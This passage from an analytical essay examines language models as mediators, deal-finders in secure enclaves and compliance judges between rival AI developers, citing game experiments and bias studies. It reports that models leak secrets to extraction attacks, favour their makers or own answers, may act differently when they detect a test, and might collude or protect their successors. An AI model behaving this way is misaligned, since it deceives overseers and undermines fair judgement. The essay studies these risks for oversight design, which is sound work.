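The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Together, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

For mediation, each player proposed a plan that named one action for each possible number of committed players. The players voted on the plans, and each then either committed to the winning plan or chose its own action. For contracts, the players proposed and voted on payments attached to each action, and the payments took effect only if everyone signed. The researchers also tried having players repeat the game with the same partner, and showing players how each new partner had behaved in the past.

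In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After selection for better-paid models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
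| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Mediation made most of them cooperate. GPT-4o and Qwen lowered the average, with scores of 0.24 and 0.58, because they often failed to commit to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant choice in its written reasoning but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had made such models rare, cooperation was complete. Contracts did better than mediation at first because the weaker models accepted a good contract more reliably than they committed to a good mediator. But contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and rival developers may have no one who can.

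The scores behind the average also vary widely between games. On the same scale, mediation scored 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.81 in the trust game, but 0.67 in the traveller's dilemma and only 0.47 in the public goods game. The public goods score is low partly because that game had three players. If only two contribute, they just break even, so contributors gain only if all three commit. If each player independently commits 80% of the time, two players will both commit 64% of the time, but three will all commit only 51%.

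Some of the proposed plans were also unsound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of all proposed plans made joint commitment an equilibrium. The rates were about 22% lower in the other two games. The unsound plans matter less because the players need only one good plan. When the payoffs are known, an ordinary program could check each plan by comparing a few numbers and reject the unsound ones before the vote. AI developers would have to run that check on estimated payoffs, so a plan could pass and still fail in practice.

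The experiments also included the stag hunt, an assurance game. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.71 with mediation. After selection, the average reached 5 even without a mechanism. If AI developers are in an assurance game, a mediator might therefore help most at the start, while some developers still doubt the others.

*CoopEval* gives good evidence that language models can understand a mediator and use it for the reasons the theory gives. Most of the models' written explanations appealed to their own payoffs or to equilibrium play, as classified by GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players. But the experiments did not test whether an AI system could be trusted as the mediator, because the mediator was a fixed rule that the software executed perfectly. It always had correct information about who had committed, and no player could commit and then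 cheat. The players were models from 2024 and 2025 that read their payoffs from a table, whereas a company has to estimate its payoffs and might not let a model decide whether to sign.

If companies did let their agents sign, the same skill could harm the public. The researchers warn that agents may collude in ways that harm others.

### A language model that looks for a deal

Before developers can sign a plan, they have to agree on its terms, and a developer that says how long it would wait gives its rivals useful information. One proposal is to let a language model in a secure enclave look for a deal. Each developer would send the enclave its true position in encrypted form. A developer might, for example, accept a six-month pause in large training runs if two named rivals did the same, but want an exemption for safety research. If some set of measures was acceptable to everyone, the model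 would report the minimum terms. Otherwise it would report only that there was no deal, and the enclave would delete everything.

A language model suits this job because developers' positions are hard to reduce to numbers. An ordinary program can check whether two ranges of months overlap, but not whether two companies mean the same thing by "safety research".

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, set out the general idea of using a model as a trusted third party. They illustrate it with two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (whole numbers up to a certain size) and the only permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). The arrangement has to meet three conditions:

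- The model keeps no memory of what it has read.
- Fixed rules, which the users can verify, control what goes in and what comes out.
- The model is capable of the task and behaves as the users expect.

Shumailov and colleagues said in 2025 that all three were only partly achievable. They also accepted that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. Nobody can prove that a model will interpret an imprecise request correctly, but a model can handle tasks too unstructured for cryptography. There is also no standard for who should run the model. They suggested a neutral host that all the participants trust, so the arrangement would still need a trusted institution.

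An enclave hides what happens inside it, but the model's answers can still reveal secrets. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built what they describe as the first working version of the idea and attacked it. In one test, each of three models held a private document and answered other parties' questions about it. When the questions came from software designed to extract secrets, two of the models revealed protected details every time, and the third did so more than half the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Across all their tests, this reduced leaks to 5% or less.

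A 5% leak rate would still be too high for a leading developer's secrets if a rival could keep asking, because 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one leak. The true rate could also be higher. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, both filtered the answers and judged whether they had leaked a secret in paraphrase, so a paraphrase it could not recognise would have escaped both checks. The models that held the secrets were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

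A deal-finding model is easier to protect, since it can return "no deal" without giving reasons. But if there are only two developers, even that result reveals to each that the other's terms were the obstacle. If they can resubmit, one can search for the other's limit. Suppose A knows that the longest pause B would accept is between 0 and 12 months. Each well-chosen submission halves the range, so five narrow it to about 11 days. Allowing each developer only one submission would prevent this.

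The enclave also cannot make developers report their positions honestly. Suppose A wants a pause of at least two months, B would accept up to six, and the model picks the midpoint, four months. If A claims to need at least five, the pause becomes five and a half months. If B also misreports and claims a maximum of four, the model finds no deal, although both would have accepted one. Myerson and Forges studied this problem with an ideal mediator, and a more capable model does not remove it.

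A model that only announces acceptable terms is an advising mediator and can't enforce the deal. Once the developers had agreed, a fixed program with control over the releases would have to take over and enforce it.

### A judge that one of the parties built

A language model would add the most value in judging compliance, but it could also do the most damage there. It might read thousands of pages of test records and decide whether a developer's model was safe to release.

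The most capable AI judges may come from the companies they would be judging. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. On their scale, a score of 1 means a company's models are entirely favourable to their own maker and entirely unfavourable to the others, and 0 means they treat their maker and the others alike. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

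The direction of the bias varies with the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports two experiments in which Claude models again favoured Anthropic, but GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google. Developers therefore cannot predict a judge's bias from who made it and would have to measure it on the intended task.

Hiding the developers' names does not always prevent bias. Finke and Casper also used models as judges, to score how favourably each answer treated a company, and found no bias when the judges did not know whose answer they were reading. But Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a strong bias in a different task. They had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the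 other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers the others ranked among the worst. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias.

These results do not necessarily conflict, because rating how kindly a text treats a company is different from choosing the best answer. Judging which of two developers' models better handled a dangerous request would be closer to the medical task.

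The bias extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open-weight models and never let a model judge its own answers. In head-to-head comparisons, judges still gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same models. Much of this effect was associated with judges finding text from their own family easier to predict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers seven languages, also found that most judges favoured related models more than human raters and unrelated judges did.

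The average advantage in the experiments by Awuni and colleagues was 6.7 points. Suppose a bias of that size meant that a judge wrongly released B's model in 6.7% of cases while A's waited. With the original payoffs, A could tolerate this, because the rate is well under its limit of 75%. If being left behind would ruin A, the limit falls to 5.6% and A could not tolerate it. A modest bias can therefore matter when the stakes are high, though preferences between answers may not carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts in this way.

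### Persuading the judge and testing it

Developers would also write much of what the judge read. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that the order, length and emotional tone of answers can affect a model's verdict. In an experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, some long answers still scored well after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner 55% of the time.

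A developer can exploit such weaknesses more easily in an AI judge than in a human auditor, because a developer with a copy of the judge can try thousands of versions of a report and submit the one that scores best. Keeping the judge secret would make this harder, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that users who want to verify everything that runs in an enclave can effectively use only open models. Developers would therefore have to choose between being able to inspect the judge and preventing their rivals from practising on it.

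They could look for bias before appointing a judge, but finding it takes many cases. Ansari and colleagues calculated that detecting a judge that preferred its own answers 65% of the time, instead of 50%, would take about 114 comparisons. By the same method, detecting a preference of 56.7% would take nearly 600. A mediator that ruled on a few releases a year would never reach that number, so almost all the evidence would have to come from trials.

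A model might behave differently if it detects that it is in a trial. Finke and Casper found that, at all four companies whose models favoured their makers, the newest models were the least biased. Those models may be fairer, or they may be better at detecting a test. At least 23 responses from two Claude models raised the possibility that the user was testing them, for example with a fabricated document. An enclave can prove that the judge is the same model that passed the trial, but not that it will be as impartial when a real release depends on its verdict.

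How to respond also depends on where the bias comes from. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have intended it, that training on text such as employees' writing might have produced it by accident, or that a model might have developed a tendency to protect its maker on its own. Choosing a judge from a company outside the agreement would help if one of the parties had planted the bias, and the model's maker could try to train out an accidental one. But if models tend to protect themselves or their makers without anyone intending it, an honest company could unknowingly supply a biased judge. Such a tendency would matter most when a model has to decide whether to hold back its own successor, and none of these experiments tested that.

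### Panels, narrow questions and appeals

Ansari and colleagues recommend using several judges from different model families. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three must agree before a release, an unsafe model gets through 0.1% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, the same rule blocks a safe model 27% of the time. With a majority vote, both error rates would be 2.8%.

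Those figures are too optimistic if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If all three always err together, the error rate stays at 10% under any voting rule. Awuni and colleagues also found that changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel that gave each model family equal weight. If every developer supplied one judge and a release needed unanimous approval, each developer's model could block its rivals' products. Excluding a developer's model from its own case would not help when there are only two developers, because the rival's model would then decide alone. The panel would need judges from companies with no stake in the result, and those judges might be less capable.

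Narrower questions would leave less room for bias by the judge and persuasion by the parties. Developers could submit test records in a fixed format, and the judge could answer only "pass" or "fail" and point to the evidence. Some bias would remain. In the medical study, it persisted whether or not the judges scored the answers against set criteria, and Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found it even when judges used a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders can cancel a preference for whichever comes first, but Awuni and colleagues had to treat every verdict that changed with the order as a tie, which discarded any real difference between the answers.

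A language model adds less when the question is narrow, because an ordinary program can check whether a score exceeds an agreed limit or whether a file matches the one that passed. A language model is most useful for questions that are harder to specify, such as whether a training run was really safety research, but developers would also find verdicts on those questions the hardest to prove wrong.

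For those questions, developers would want a right of appeal to people. That right would have to cover models wrongly passed as well as models wrongly failed. A developer whose model failed would know it had grounds to appeal, but if the judge wrongly passed B's model, the harm would fall on A, which could not see B's records. A would need an auditor with access to those records to appeal on its behalf, so the shortage of trusted auditors would return, though they would have fewer cases to review. Human reviewers may also disagree. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only two-thirds of them.

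The mediator would also have to hold every model until the time for appeals had passed, since it could not undo a mistaken release. Each appeal would then delay all the developers, including those whose models had passed, and a developer that was behind could appeal just to gain time. A fee refunded only if the appeal succeeded would discourage this, much as a deposit discourages cheating.
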